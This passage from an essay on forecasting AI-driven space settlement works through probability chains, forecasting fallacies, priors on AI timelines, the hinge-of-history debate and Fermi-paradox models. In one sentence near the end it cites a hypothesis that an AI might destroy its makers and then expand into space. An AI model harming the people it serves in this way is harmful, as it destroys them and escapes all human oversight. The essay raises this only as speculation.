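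The percentages below are illustrative guesses, and readers can replace them with their own. In the 2040 columns, each step has to happen early enough to leave time for the later ones.

| Step, given that the earlier ones succeed | Settlement by 2040 | Settlement ever | Machines by 2040 | Machines ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI can do nearly all cognitive work | 60% | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| 2. AI greatly speeds up research | 60% | 80% | 60% | 80% |
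| 3. AI and robots multiply industry | 40% | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| 4. Expansion is feasible at a price somebody can pay | 30% | 80% | 40% | 90% |
| 5. Someone does it and nothing stops them | 20% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| All five | 0.9% | 28% | 2.9% | 41% |

The 60 percent for the first step is higher than the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel implied, which was about 20 percent by 2039, but lower than the view of people like Patel, who expect superintelligence by 2030, would suggest. Settlement gets lower figures than machine expansion in the last two steps because settlers need air, food and a reason to go.

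The 2040 figures are far lower than the others mainly for lack of time.

Raising a step's probability from $p$ to $p + 0.1$ multiplies the probability of the whole chain by $(p+0.1)/p$. A ten-point change therefore changes the result by half when the step is at 20 percent, but only by a ninth when it is at 90 percent. The next table shows the effect of lowering and raising each step by ten points while the others stay fixed.

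| Step changed by ten points | Settlement by 2040 | Settlement ever | Machines by 2040 | Machines ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI ability | 0.7–1.0% | 25–31% | 2.4–3.4% | 37–46% |
| 2. Research | 0.7–1.0% | 24–31% | 2.4–3.4% | 36–47% |
| 3. Industry | 0.6–1.1% | 24–31% | 2.2–3.6% | 36–47% |
| 4. Feasibility | 0.6–1.2% | 24–31% | 2.2–3.6% | 37–46% |
| 5. Choice | 0.4–1.3% | 23–32% | 2.3–3.5% | 36–47% |
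| All five together | 0.15–2.9% | 14–51% | 0.9–7.4% | 22–73% |

No single change of ten points matters much, except perhaps to the choice of settling by 2040. But leaning slightly in the same direction at every step changes the chance of settlement by 2040 by a factor of about 20. An optimist and a pessimist could easily differ by that much while both being reasonable about each step.

The product covers only colonisation that happens through this chain. Suppose that, when the chain fails, settlement still has a 20 percent chance of happening eventually by some other route, such as a rich government paying for it. The total is then

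$$0.28 + 0.72 \times 0.20 \approx 0.42$$

So the chance that people ever settle space would be 42 percent, while the chance that AI causes it in the predicted way would still be 28 percent.

### Why detailed stories sound likely

People often judge a story to be more probable than one of its own parts, though it never can be. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) called this the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. In their best-known test, they described Linda, an outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. The great majority of people ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller", even though every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

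Professional forecasters made the same mistake. In July 1982 the researchers questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The average estimate was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for both events.

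People seem to make this error more often when one fact could help cause the other. Tversky and Kahneman asked students about a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58 percent thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the question instead paired one man's age with an unrelated man's heart attack, so that age could no longer explain it, the share fell to 29 percent. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause, and that this probability, which is higher than the probability of both happening, pulls up their estimate of both.

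Forecasts about AI and space often say what will cause the predicted event, and adding these causes can make a forecast sound more likely while making it less probable. "Companies will be mining asteroids by 2040" sounds more plausible with the added claim that AI will first make energy almost free, and that this energy will be used to turn seawater into rocket fuel, as in the route Hassabis described. The longer forecast is less probable because asteroid mining could also happen without almost free energy. Yudkowsky's essay *Conjunction Fallacy* therefore suggests counting the details that a futurist adds to a prediction.

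### Why long chains look hopeless

Yudkowsky has also warned about the opposite error, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His example is Nate Silver, a statistician known for his election forecasts. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50 percent chance, and arrived at about 2 percent. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the stages. By Silver's figures, he had a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74 percent.

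Yudkowsky argues that people who multiply the probabilities of many steps get too low an answer because of three habits. They judge each step's chances as they look today, without imagining a world where the earlier steps have succeeded. They ignore other ways of reaching the same result. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so splitting a claim into more steps always makes it look less likely. For example, ten steps at 80 percent each give 11 percent, and twenty give about 1 percent.

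The first habit is hard to break even for people who know about it. Yudkowsky points out that imagining Trump winning four stages changes a forecaster's mind much less than watching him win them.

A shared cause shows how large the error can be. Suppose nobody knows whether practical engineering problems give way easily to huge amounts of machine intelligence, and either answer is equally likely. If they do, each of the first four steps has a 90 percent chance. If they don't, each has 30 percent. Viewed separately, every step then has a 60 percent chance, and multiplying those figures gives 13 percent. The correct calculation is

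$$0.5\times 0.9^4 + 0.5\times 0.3^4 \approx 0.33$$

| Step | Chance viewed separately | Chance given the earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI ability | 60% | 60% |
| 2. Research | 60% | 75% |
| 3. Industry | 60% | 84% |
| 4. Feasibility | 60% | 88% |
| All four | 13% | 33% |

Each success is evidence that engineering problems are the easy kind. After two successes, the probability that they are has risen from 50 to 90 percent, so the remaining steps seem much more likely to succeed. In this case, the mistake understates the chain's probability by a factor of two and a half.

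The last step doesn't belong in that calculation, because AI's skill at engineering is weak evidence about whether anyone wants to live on Mars. Success at one step can even make a later one less likely. For example, if robots do the work, people have less reason to settle there.

Yudkowsky goes too far when he advises against this style of reasoning altogether. A commenter who had taken part in a large forecasting tournament recalled that the best forecasters broke questions into parts all the time. Another commenter complained that the word "fallacy" makes it easy to dismiss an estimate without finding anything wrong with it.

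An estimate by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders shows why that complaint is fair. They split "transformative AGI by 2043", which they define as a much higher bar than AGI, into necessary steps and gave each a probability between 16 and 95 percent. Multiplying these gave 0.4 percent, far below what they would otherwise have guessed. A critic objected that some steps would tend to succeed together, such as cheap AI and a huge expansion of chip production. They replied that they had allowed for this, and that their 46 percent for chips would otherwise have been much lower. To refute them, a critic has to say which figure is too low and why. But when people calculate a figure so far from their own intuition, they should recheck the calculation, the intuition or both.

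People can skew an estimate by adding alternative routes, just as they can by adding steps. A determined optimist can always think of ten routes, and if these are independent and each has a 10 percent chance, the chance that at least one works is 65 percent.

### Choosing a starting estimate

A forecaster can check a chain against a reference class, a group of similar past cases whose success rate serves as a starting estimate. But every prediction belongs to many such classes, and their success rates differ.

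A settlement by 2040 is a dated plan to send people beyond Earth's orbit. Of six such plans (Apollo, von Braun's, O'Neill's, one from each President Bush, and SpaceX's 2016 Mars plan), only Apollo met its date, which suggests a chance of about 17 percent. A settlement is also an outpost that has to become self-supporting. People have lived year-round at Antarctic stations since the 1950s, and no station has come close to feeding and supplying itself, which suggests a chance of almost zero. If robots mass-produce the equipment, the best comparison may be solar panels, which beat nearly every forecast.

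Forecasters can get the answer they want by choosing the reference class. It helps to try several, and to prefer classes that share a cause with the prediction over those that only share a subject. Apollo was about space, but each mission only had to bring three people back alive after about a week, whereas a colony would have to keep people alive for much longer.

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) addresses a harder case, an event that has never happened. Davidson starts from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the Sun will rise tomorrow. Applied to AGI, the rule treats each year of AI research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. If every value of that chance is equally plausible at the start, then after $n$ failures the chance of success in the next year is $1/(n+2)$.

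For the years from 2021 to 2036, this gives about 20 percent. Davidson rejects that figure because the same rule would have given AGI a 50 percent chance in the first year of research. He lets the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year instead. If it is 1 in $X$, then after $n$ failed years the chance of success within another $m$ years is, in the simplest version,

$$P = \frac{m}{X+n+m-1}$$

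Laplace's rule is the case $X = 2$. To choose a better $X$, Davidson looked at classes such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He settled on a range from 100 to 1,000, with 300 in the middle. With $n = 65$ for the years from 1956 to 2020 and $m = 16$, the result is 9 percent for $X = 100$, 4 percent for $X = 300$ and 1 percent for $X = 1{,}000$.

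AI researchers and computing power have grown so fast that a few recent years contain a large share of all the effort ever put into AI. When Davidson treated each year of a researcher's work, rather than each calendar year, as a trial, his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4 percent to 8 percent. Using computing power instead raised it to 15 percent. He weighted these versions together, with a 10 percent initial chance that AGI is impossible, and reached 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. Other assumptions he found reasonable gave 1 to 18 percent for 2036.

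A more optimistic starting point can produce a more pessimistic forecast. Davidson gave an example in replies to readers of *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, his summary of the work. Someone starts with a 20 percent chance that AGI is impossible and otherwise trusts Laplace's rule. After more than 60 years of failure, the rule fits the evidence so poorly that this person is over 90 percent sure AGI is impossible and gives it only a 1.6 percent chance of arriving by 2036. If they had started with $X = 100$ instead of Laplace's rule, the failures would have surprised them much less, and they would give it a 6.3 percent chance.

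The method deliberately ignores how good AI has become, so 8 percent would be a poor forecast today. It is useful for showing how strong the other evidence has to be. Sixty-five years without AGI is too short a period to justify a tiny probability, and anyone who proposes one has to argue that AGI looked centuries away when research began.

### Is this century likely to be special?

If machines start spreading through the galaxy this century, people alive now may be able to affect everything that follows. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2020) argued that we should be very suspicious of any reasoning that makes us so influential, by which he means able to do a lot of expected good by spending resources now instead of investing them for later.

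MacAskill's argument treats each person as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. If 100 trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million. Raising that chance to 1 in 10 would take evidence that is about 10 million times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The equivalent figure for a well-run medical trial that only just reaches statistical significance is around 3. MacAskill doubts that informal arguments about superintelligence could be millions of times stronger evidence than such a trial.

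He also calls the claim "fishy". Every order of a shuffled pack is equally improbable, but if the cards are dealt from two to ace in every suit, we suspect that nobody shuffled them. Someone who concludes that they live at the most important moment in history should likewise suspect their own reasoning.

Toby Ord objected to the starting estimate, on which the conclusion mostly depends. Some events, such as human extinction or one group fixing its values on the future for good, can happen only once, so they should be more likely in early centuries than in late ones. With a rule like Laplace's and about 2,000 past centuries of *Homo sapiens*, Ord got about 1 in 2,000 for this century. Counting human lives instead of years, he got about 1 in 20, because roughly a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now. MacAskill answered that such a rule depends heavily on when one starts counting,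 and that it would have given the first person ever an even chance of being the strongest person ever. Ord replied that he would use it only for events that rule out later ones, which seems a fair restriction.

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, found a problem with inferring a tiny probability from a huge expected population. If the number of future people $N$ is uncertain, the chance of being the most influential is the average of $1/N$, which can be vastly larger than 1 divided by the average of $N$. If there is a 10 percent chance that the present generation is the last, the chance of being among the million most influential people still to come is at least 1 in 77,000. MacAskill had suggested 1 in a million trillion for a future spread across the galaxy. However, Mogensen's extra probability comes from futures in which humanity dies out early, so it does not support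 the idea that we are about to colonise the galaxy.

Karnofsky replies in *Forecasting transformative AI* by supposing that civilisation will launch a stable, galaxy-wide society at some point in the next 100,000 years. That is 1,000 centuries, so each has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one in which this happens. He then lists reasons to think this century is unusual. For example, the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and it can't keep growing at this rate for more than about 80 centuries.

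His own chain has three steps. He gave transformative AI a two-thirds chance by 2100, then at least an even chance that people soon stop being the main force in world events, and then at least an even chance that whatever replaces them can create a lasting galaxy-wide civilisation. The product is at least 17 percent. Moving from 1 in 1,000 to 17 percent takes evidence that multiplies the odds by about 200, which is a lot but far less than 10 million. The last step covers only the ability to build such a civilisation, so the chance that anyone builds one is lower.

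MacAskill has since moved closer to Karnofsky's view. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he took quite seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. For several years he had informally compared people who reasoned from broad historical trends with people who reasoned from how things work, and he thought the second group had been consistently right about the coronavirus, solar power and AI. He wished he had recorded the comparison more formally, and he admitted that superforecasters don't share many of his current views.

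His original argument still has some force against anyone who is *confident* that galactic expansion begins this century. It has very little force against the claim that expansion will happen eventually, and none against the prediction of an orbital data centre or a lunar mine, because neither would make us the most influential people in history. And if expansion ever begins, it is more likely to begin in a century with the first spacecraft and the first capable AI than in one picked at random.

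### Whose opinion should count?

No one is an expert on the whole chain. Karnofsky says that no field of experts exists to study his claims. But several of the steps do have experts, so it makes sense to ask which step a speaker knows about.

Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize for AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, so his views on whether AI will keep improving and how it could help scientists are well worth hearing. But that work taught him nothing in particular about launch prices, and chip designers and AI researchers have no special insight into how wages, investment and permits would respond to cheap robots. A metallurgist like Marinko knows more about lunar furnaces than any of them, though he may know little about how quickly AI could learn to design them. It isn't clear that expertise helps at all in predicting whether anyone will choose to live on Mars, given that Tetlock's specialists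 forecast border changes no better than other educated people.

Knowing a subject is also different from being good at predicting when things will happen. Musk understands rockets far better than most of his critics, but their predicted dates have been more accurate. Unlike most chief executives, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe both their expertise and their forecasting records so that readers can judge them, and they note that credentials don't guarantee accuracy.

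A speaker's incentives affect how much weight a statement deserves as evidence. If the head of an AI company would promise abundance whether or not he expected it, the promise is almost worthless as evidence, even if it turns out to be true. A warning in the same company's prospectus is a little more informative, though lawyers insist on such warnings anyway. The best evidence is an admission that weakens the speaker's own case, like Narayanan and Kapoor's footnote that recursive self-improvement could invalidate their thesis.

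Agreement among colleagues, who read each other's drafts and share assumptions, is also weaker evidence than agreement among strangers. Karnofsky, Cotra, Davidson, Muehlhauser and Binder have all contributed to the case for taking very fast change seriously, and all five have worked for the same funder, Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky discloses his connection. The five use quite different methods, and their arguments may still be right.

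### Making an estimate

The whole procedure is short enough to show for one case.

1. **Define the outcome.** At least 1,000 people live permanently off Earth and grow most of their own food.
2. **Date it.** The deadline is the end of 2040. "Ever" needs a separate estimate.
3. **Split it.** Use only steps that call for different evidence, and judge each as if the earlier ones had succeeded. The illustrative chain gives 0.9 percent. Allowing another 0.5 for routes that don't need AI brings the total to 1.4.
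4. **Estimate it in another way.** Davidson says his method works for technologies other than AGI. People have been flying in space since 1961, so $n$ is 66 and $m$ is 14. With $X$ at 1,000, 300 and 100, the formula gives 1.3, 3.7 and 7.8 percent. The highest figure is hard to believe, because the method ignores how far there is to go from a few people in orbit to 1,000 settlers.
5. **State a range.** Moving all five steps by ten points, and keeping the 0.5 for other routes, gives about 0.7 to 3.4 percent. Together with the lower two results from Davidson's method, that suggests a range of roughly 0.5 to 4 percent.

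If the two methods had given 1 percent and 40 percent, averaging them would have been a mistake. The forecaster would first need to find out which assumption caused the gap.

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates gives a best estimate of 1.6 percent for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AGI, but he argues for publishing the full range of results because an average misleads when the probabilities of the steps could be wrong by several factors of ten. The average is all that matters to someone placing a single bet on a settlement by 2040, but the range is more useful for deciding what to investigate next. In the chain considered here, most of the range's width comes from the last three steps.

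## What observations should raise or lower confidence?

An estimate such as 0.5 to 4 percent for a settlement by 2040 should change as evidence comes in. To work out by how much, it helps to turn the probability into odds. A probability $p$ corresponds to odds of $p/(1-p)$, so 50 percent means odds of 1 and 80 percent means odds of 4. Then

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{observation if the claim is true})}{P(\text{observation if the claim is false})}$$

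The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. An observation with a ratio above 1 supports the claim, and one with a ratio below 1 counts against it. If the ratio is close to 1, the observation should hardly change confidence in the claim, however exciting it is.

### One catch, three claims

SpaceX's catch of a Starship upper stage in November 2026 bears on several claims, including that launching a kilogram will cost the company less than $100 by 2035. Suppose a forecaster gave this claim a 50 percent chance before the flight, and that a catch by the end of 2026 was 80 percent likely if the claim is true and 20 percent likely if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the odds rise from 1 to 4 and the probability from 50 to 80 percent. These figures are guesses, like the others in the table.

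| Claim | Before the catch | Likelihood ratio | After the catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch costs less than $100 per kilogram by 2035 | 50% | 4 | 80% |
| Human settlement by 2040 | 2% | 1.6 | 3.2% |
| Human settlement ever | 42% | 1.1 | 44% |

The catch is weak evidence about whether people will ever settle space, because SpaceX needs a reusable Starship for its satellites and would have attempted the catch either way. The last row uses assumed probabilities for the catch of 53 percent if people eventually settle space and 48 percent if they never do. But a settlement by 2040 could hardly happen without cheap launch, so its probability rises in proportion to that of cheap launch. It stays very low because settlers would still lack most of what they need.

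The same reasoning applies to failures. If SpaceX had not caught an upper stage by the end of 2026, the ratio for cheap launch would have been 20/80, and the estimate would have fallen to 20 percent. The forecaster thought the two results equally likely, so the estimates of 80 and 20 percent must average to the original 50. Anyone who would have excused a failure as a normal part of testing should raise their estimate only slightly after the success.

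The booster on the same flight missed its catch because its engines stopped firing too soon, according to ABC News' *SpaceX's Starship returns from orbit, caught by launch pad arms* (2026). That is only weak evidence against cheap launch, because SpaceX had caught boosters before. A better test will be whether SpaceX can refly a stage quickly, which it has yet to do with either one, according to Wall's *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?* (2026). If a caught stage needed months of repairs, Starship would have the same problem as the Space Shuttle.

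### What to watch for at each step

The dates below are rough guesses about when someone could make each observation, and don't imply that it will happen.

| Step | Would support it | Would undermine it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI ability | AI completes open-ended research that would take a person months, and expert reviewers who don't know the author accept it | Abilities stall for two years while computing power keeps growing | 2027–2030 |
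| 2. Research | Progress keeps getting faster although spending on chips grows no faster than before | The pace stays flat after AI takes over most of the research | 2028–2032 |
| 3. Industry | Robots make most of the parts of new robots; a large country's energy use or physical output doubles within a few years | Robots stay unreliable outside tests, even after AI can do most office work | Robots: around 2030. Doubling: mid-2030s or later |
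| 4. Feasibility | One upper stage flies ten times; machines make metal or solar cells on the Moon; a crew lives for a year without resupply | Launch costs don't fall; sealed habitats keep failing | Launch: by 2030. The rest: 2030s or later |
| 5. Choice | Someone pays to send settlers or self-copying machines without needing customers on Earth | A lasting worldwide halt to AI development; a catastrophe | Any time |

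Several of these tests work only if the details are right. A stall in AI counts against the first step only if computing power is still growing, because otherwise a shortage of chips could explain it. Reviewers of AI's research shouldn't know who wrote it, and Narayanan and Kapoor's test was weak on this point. SpaceX's own launch costs are more informative than its prices, which may stay high for lack of competition. Videos of robots are poor evidence because the maker chooses which attempt to show. Factories renting more robots after a year of renting them would be better evidence.

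Energy use is a good measure of an industrial explosion because it is hard to fake and governments already publish it, but it would reveal the explosion late. In Binder's model, the first doubling takes about four years, so an explosion that began in 2032 would not pass this test until 2036. The share of robot parts that robots make would show the change sooner, but nobody publishes that figure.

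A crew could attempt the year without resupply in a sealed building on Earth at any time. A failure would be strong evidence against an early settlement, but a success would leave radiation and low gravity untested. The same test can't be run on the Moon until there is a base there.

Evidence about machine expansion may take much longer to arrive. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, the independent researcher Sergey Ivliev lists six abilities that a civilisation needs before its industry can spread without constant help from home:

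- AI that can plan and manage distant operations for decades
- robots that build, maintain and partly repair themselves
- processing of local materials
- local manufacture of critical parts
- computers that run for centuries
- probes that have a real chance of reaching another star

Humanity has prototypes for some of these. Ivliev guesses that all six could exist in 50 to 200 years if AI and robotics keep improving, though he admits that nobody can predict this with confidence. If he is right, the full set won't exist before about 2076, but a lunar smelter could be running decades earlier.

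A lasting halt to AI development would break the chain at both its first and last steps. It would lower confidence much less in the claim that people will ever settle space, because that claim doesn't depend on AI. A halt of two or three years would hardly affect estimates without a deadline, but it would use up much of the time left before 2040.

### Events that only feel relevant

Musk aims to launch 10,000 Starships a year by 2030, which is more than one an hour. In March 2026, SpaceX, Tesla and xAI announced Terafab, a chip plant in Texas meant to produce a terawatt of AI computing capacity a year, about fifty times the world's output at the time. Most of that capacity would go into orbit. Ivliev takes such plans as evidence that rich companies are seriously pursuing the parts of an off-world industry. The plans are evidence of interest, but Musk has usually missed his deadlines.

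Suppose a company would announce such a target 90 percent of the time if it were going to meet it and 80 percent of the time if it weren't. The ratio of those probabilities is 1.125, so the announcement would raise an estimate of 50 percent to 53 percent. Treating many announcements as independent is a greater danger. Ten would more than triple the odds, although they all come from the same few people with the same reasons to sound confident. Ten news reports of a single catch should likewise count as one observation.

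Funding rounds are slightly better evidence, because investors lose money if they are wrong. But someone who buys shares in an AI company may expect only that it will sell a lot of software. An investment would be stronger evidence about space if the company could repay it only by making metal on the Moon.

Forecasters can get better at choosing what to watch. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters about which events would significantly change their minds about the risk from AI, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how informative the answer to each question would be about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, the average question due to be settled in 2030 was nine times as informative as the most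 popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. The panel was small and the study was about extinction rather than space, but the result suggests that the most popular forecasting questions are often poor tests.

People who disagree may also need different tests. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a group worried about AI and a sceptical group. The sceptics mostly found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but would change their views if AI showed dangerous abilities in the real world. The worried group's most informative questions were mainly about alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. So people who doubt the industrial explosion and people who expect it should each write down beforehand what would change their minds.

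### Nobody seems to have done it before

Astronomers have so far found no sign of a civilisation spreading through our galaxy or any other. One survey of about 100,000 galaxies found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85 percent of the starlight.

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos, "Where are they?", meaning extraterrestrial civilisations. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (Haqq-Misra and Baum, 2009) cites estimates that a civilisation could spread across the galaxy in one million to 100 million years. The galaxy's disc is about 10 billion years old, 100 times the longest of those estimates. The Fermi paradox is the conflict between how long civilisations have had to spread and the lack of any sign of them.

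The easier it is to spread between stars, the stranger it is that we see no sign of other civilisations. Perhaps none would bother if it meant moving millions of people, but if one self-copying probe is enough, expansion would take only a single willing group at any time in billions of years. Armstrong and Sandberg's designs make the puzzle worse, because such probes could also have come from other galaxies.

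Even if 99 percent of civilisations destroyed themselves, the remaining 1 percent could still fill the galaxy, so self-destruction is a weak explanation for why we see no others. The economist Robin Hanson therefore suggested that there is a Great Filter, one or more steps between dead matter and an expanding civilisation that almost nothing gets past. Humanity is already past the hard step if it was the origin of life, but our chances of reaching other stars are poor if it comes after the invention of computers.

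### How uncertainty reduces the puzzle

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the paradox comes mostly from false precision. People usually estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy with the Drake equation:

$$N = R_* \, f_p \, n_e \, f_l \, f_i \, f_c \, L$$

Here $R_*$ is the number of stars that form each year, $f_p$ is the share of stars with planets, and $n_e$ is the number of habitable planets around each of those stars. The next three factors are the share of habitable planets that develop life, the share of planets with life that develop intelligence, and the share of intelligent species that become detectable. $L$ is how many years a detectable civilisation lasts. Most people use a single best guess for each factor, which amounts to claiming that they know every factor exactly.

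A simplified example shows what goes wrong. Suppose a star needs nine lucky events to produce a civilisation, and the probability of each is somewhere between 0 and 0.2. The middle value is 0.1, and nine of those multiply to one in a billion. With 100 billion stars, we should expect 100 civilisations, and the chance of finding none is

$$e^{-100} \approx 3.7\times10^{-44}$$

But if each of the nine probabilities is equally likely to take any value in its range, the galaxy has a 21 percent chance of being empty. A few of the nine may be very small, which makes the product of all nine tiny. The average number of civilisations is still 100, because it comes mostly from the rare cases in which nearly all nine are large.

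Nobody knows how life began, and Sandberg and colleagues think estimates of how often life begins could reasonably span 200 powers of ten. When they put ranges of values into the Drake equation, the mean number of civilisations in the galaxy was 27 million but the median was 0.32. They then calculated how much different kinds of failure to detect other civilisations should change the result.

| Evidence considered | Chance we are alone in the galaxy | Chance we are alone in the observable universe |
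|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation found in a sample of 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within about 59 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide civilisation among 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| Nobody has ever settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The last row has by far the largest effect, because settlers would have had so long to get here.

The silence also lowers the median estimate for how often life arises by a factor of between 7 and about $10^{37}$, but it lowers the median for how long civilisations last by a factor of two at most. The estimate for life can fall further because it was very uncertain and already allowed for tiny values. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence is only very weak evidence that humanity will soon die out or that interstellar travel is impossible. It would be stronger evidence if biologists narrowed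 the uncertainty about the earlier steps, such as the origin of life, to less than about seven powers of ten.

Their range for the origin of life is a judgment, and a critic could call it too wide. But when they instead combined other researchers' published estimates for each factor, they still got a 30 percent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 10 percent chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

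### Grabby aliens

Hanson later proposed that expanding civilisations do exist but are too far away for us to have seen them. He calls them "grabby" because they spread fast, visibly change the space they take over, and stop anyone new from arising there.

He starts from the observation that humanity seems to have appeared early. If life must pass $n$ very unlikely steps to reach our level, its chance of passing them all in time $T$ is proportional to $T^n$. With $n = 6$, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long has 64 times the chance. Some small stars will shine for trillions of years, while the universe is 13.8 billion years old. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) calculate that more than 99 percent of advanced life should therefore appear after today, unless there are very few of these unlikely steps and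 most planets around long-lived stars are uninhabitable.

Grabby aliens would explain this because once they have filled the universe, no new civilisation can arise in empty space. Any species that finds itself in empty space must therefore be early.

If the aliens travelled at less than roughly three-quarters of the speed of light, we would probably see them. Suppose one group starts a billion light years away and expands at 80 percent of light speed. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, its light takes a billion years to reach us and its ships take 1.25 billion, so we could see it for only 250 million years before it arrived. At a tenth of light speed, we could see it for nine billion years. Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe, and that we could meet one in 200 million to two billion years.

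Their model gives humanity some chance of becoming grabby and expanding into space. But if grabby civilisations develop from more common quiet ones like ours, we should expect our galaxy to have had even one other quiet civilisation only if fewer than about one in 10,000 quiet civilisations ever becomes grabby. So on this model, a radio signal from another civilisation in our galaxy should lower our confidence that humanity will colonise it.

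The model depends heavily on the number of hard steps, which is difficult to infer from one planet. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, which suggests 12 or 13 steps, but Earth will stay habitable to complex life for about another 1.1 billion years, which suggests about four. Hanson and colleagues use six as a middle value.

### Quiet machines

Hanson's aliens visibly change the space they occupy, but Ivliev thinks an expansion led by AI would be hard to detect, because most of its machines would be small, stay dormant for long periods and use little power. He imagines 10-kilogram probes travelling at 1 percent of light speed, each needing about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy. One launch a year for 10,000 years would reach every star within about 100 light years. If each probe then built two or three more, up to a billion machines could exist within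 a few million years, and we might not notice any of them from Earth.

This weakens the evidence from distant galaxies, but it doesn't explain why nobody has come here. Ivliev argues that once probes are cheap, some civilisations would send them as backups in case of disaster at home. He concludes that no old civilisation within reach of us ever developed self-sustaining industry off its home planet. Humanity hasn't either, so in his account the hard step could still be ahead of us. His case rests on general reasoning and rough estimates, and very few people have looked for alien machines. One suggestion is to search existing photographs of the Moon.

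Olson contrasts his view with two other proposals about AI. Michael Garrett suggests that AI may destroy civilisations before they have settled a second planet. Sergey Popov suggests that civilisations will leave their largest decisions to AI, which may not pursue expansion for prestige or romance. Either could lower the chance of human expansion, but to explain why we detect no aliens, it would have to stop almost every civilisation. Under Garrett's proposal, an AI that destroyed its makers might also then expand into space. Olson notes that even if most aliens lived like monks, accidents with badly designed superintelligence could be among the largest things visible in the universe.

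Expansion may also begin and then stop. Gros, in *Expanding Advanced Civilizations in the Universe*, questions the assumption that colonies inherit their founders' wish to expand. If each colony founds 0.9 new ones on average, a civilisation ends up with about ten in total, but if each founds 1.1, the number can keep growing until the galaxy is full. Our failure to detect other civilisations is therefore much stronger evidence against civilisations filling the galaxy than against their settling a few nearby stars.

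### How far should the silence move an estimate about humanity?

Consider the claim that a fair share of civilisations at our stage go on to spread across their galaxies. If practically none do, the sky is certain to look empty. If a fair share do, it looks empty only if no other civilisation arose close enough and early enough to reach us. Call the chance of that $r$. If we would certainly have noticed any that came, the likelihood ratio is

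$$\frac{P(\text{silence if many expand})}{P(\text{silence if almost none do})} = \frac{r}{1} = r$$

Sandberg and colleagues' starting figures of 52 and 38 percent suggest an $r$ of about 0.4. Suppose that, before considering aliens, someone gave humanity a 30 percent chance of spreading across the galaxy. Multiplying by $r$ lowers the odds from 0.43 to 0.17, a probability of 15 percent. With the published estimates for each factor, $r$ is between 0.1 and 0.3, and the 30 percent falls to between 4 and 11 percent. If we had only an even chance of noticing visitors, an $r$ of 0.4 would mean multiplying the odds by 0.7, and the 30 percent would fall to 23 percent.

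Cutting the estimate by about half is reasonable, and people who think life is common should cut it by more. This assumes humanity is an average civilisation, which it may not be.

There is a more pessimistic calculation, and Toby Ord, who helped to write *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, is also one of its two authors. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, use the self-indication assumption, which says that we should reason as if we were picked at random from all possible observers. This favours theories in which many observers are in our position. Let $\gamma$ be the rate at which civilisations like ours appear, $q$ the share that go on to expand, $v$ their speed, and $s$ a constant. The number of civilisations that find themselves in empty space is then proportional to $\gamma e^{-\gamma q v^3 s}$. If every power of ten for $\gamma$ is equally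 likely, adding up the possibilities gives

$$\int_0^\infty \gamma e^{-\gamma q v^3 s}\,\frac{d\gamma}{\gamma} = \frac{1}{q v^3 s}$$

Low values of $q$ and $v$ therefore gain probability, and the new estimate depends almost entirely on how much probability one initially gave to very small values. Someone who thought $q$ was equally likely to be 50 or 10 percent would lower their average estimate from 30 percent to 17. If the lower possibility were 0.1 percent instead, the average would fall from 25 percent to 0.2.

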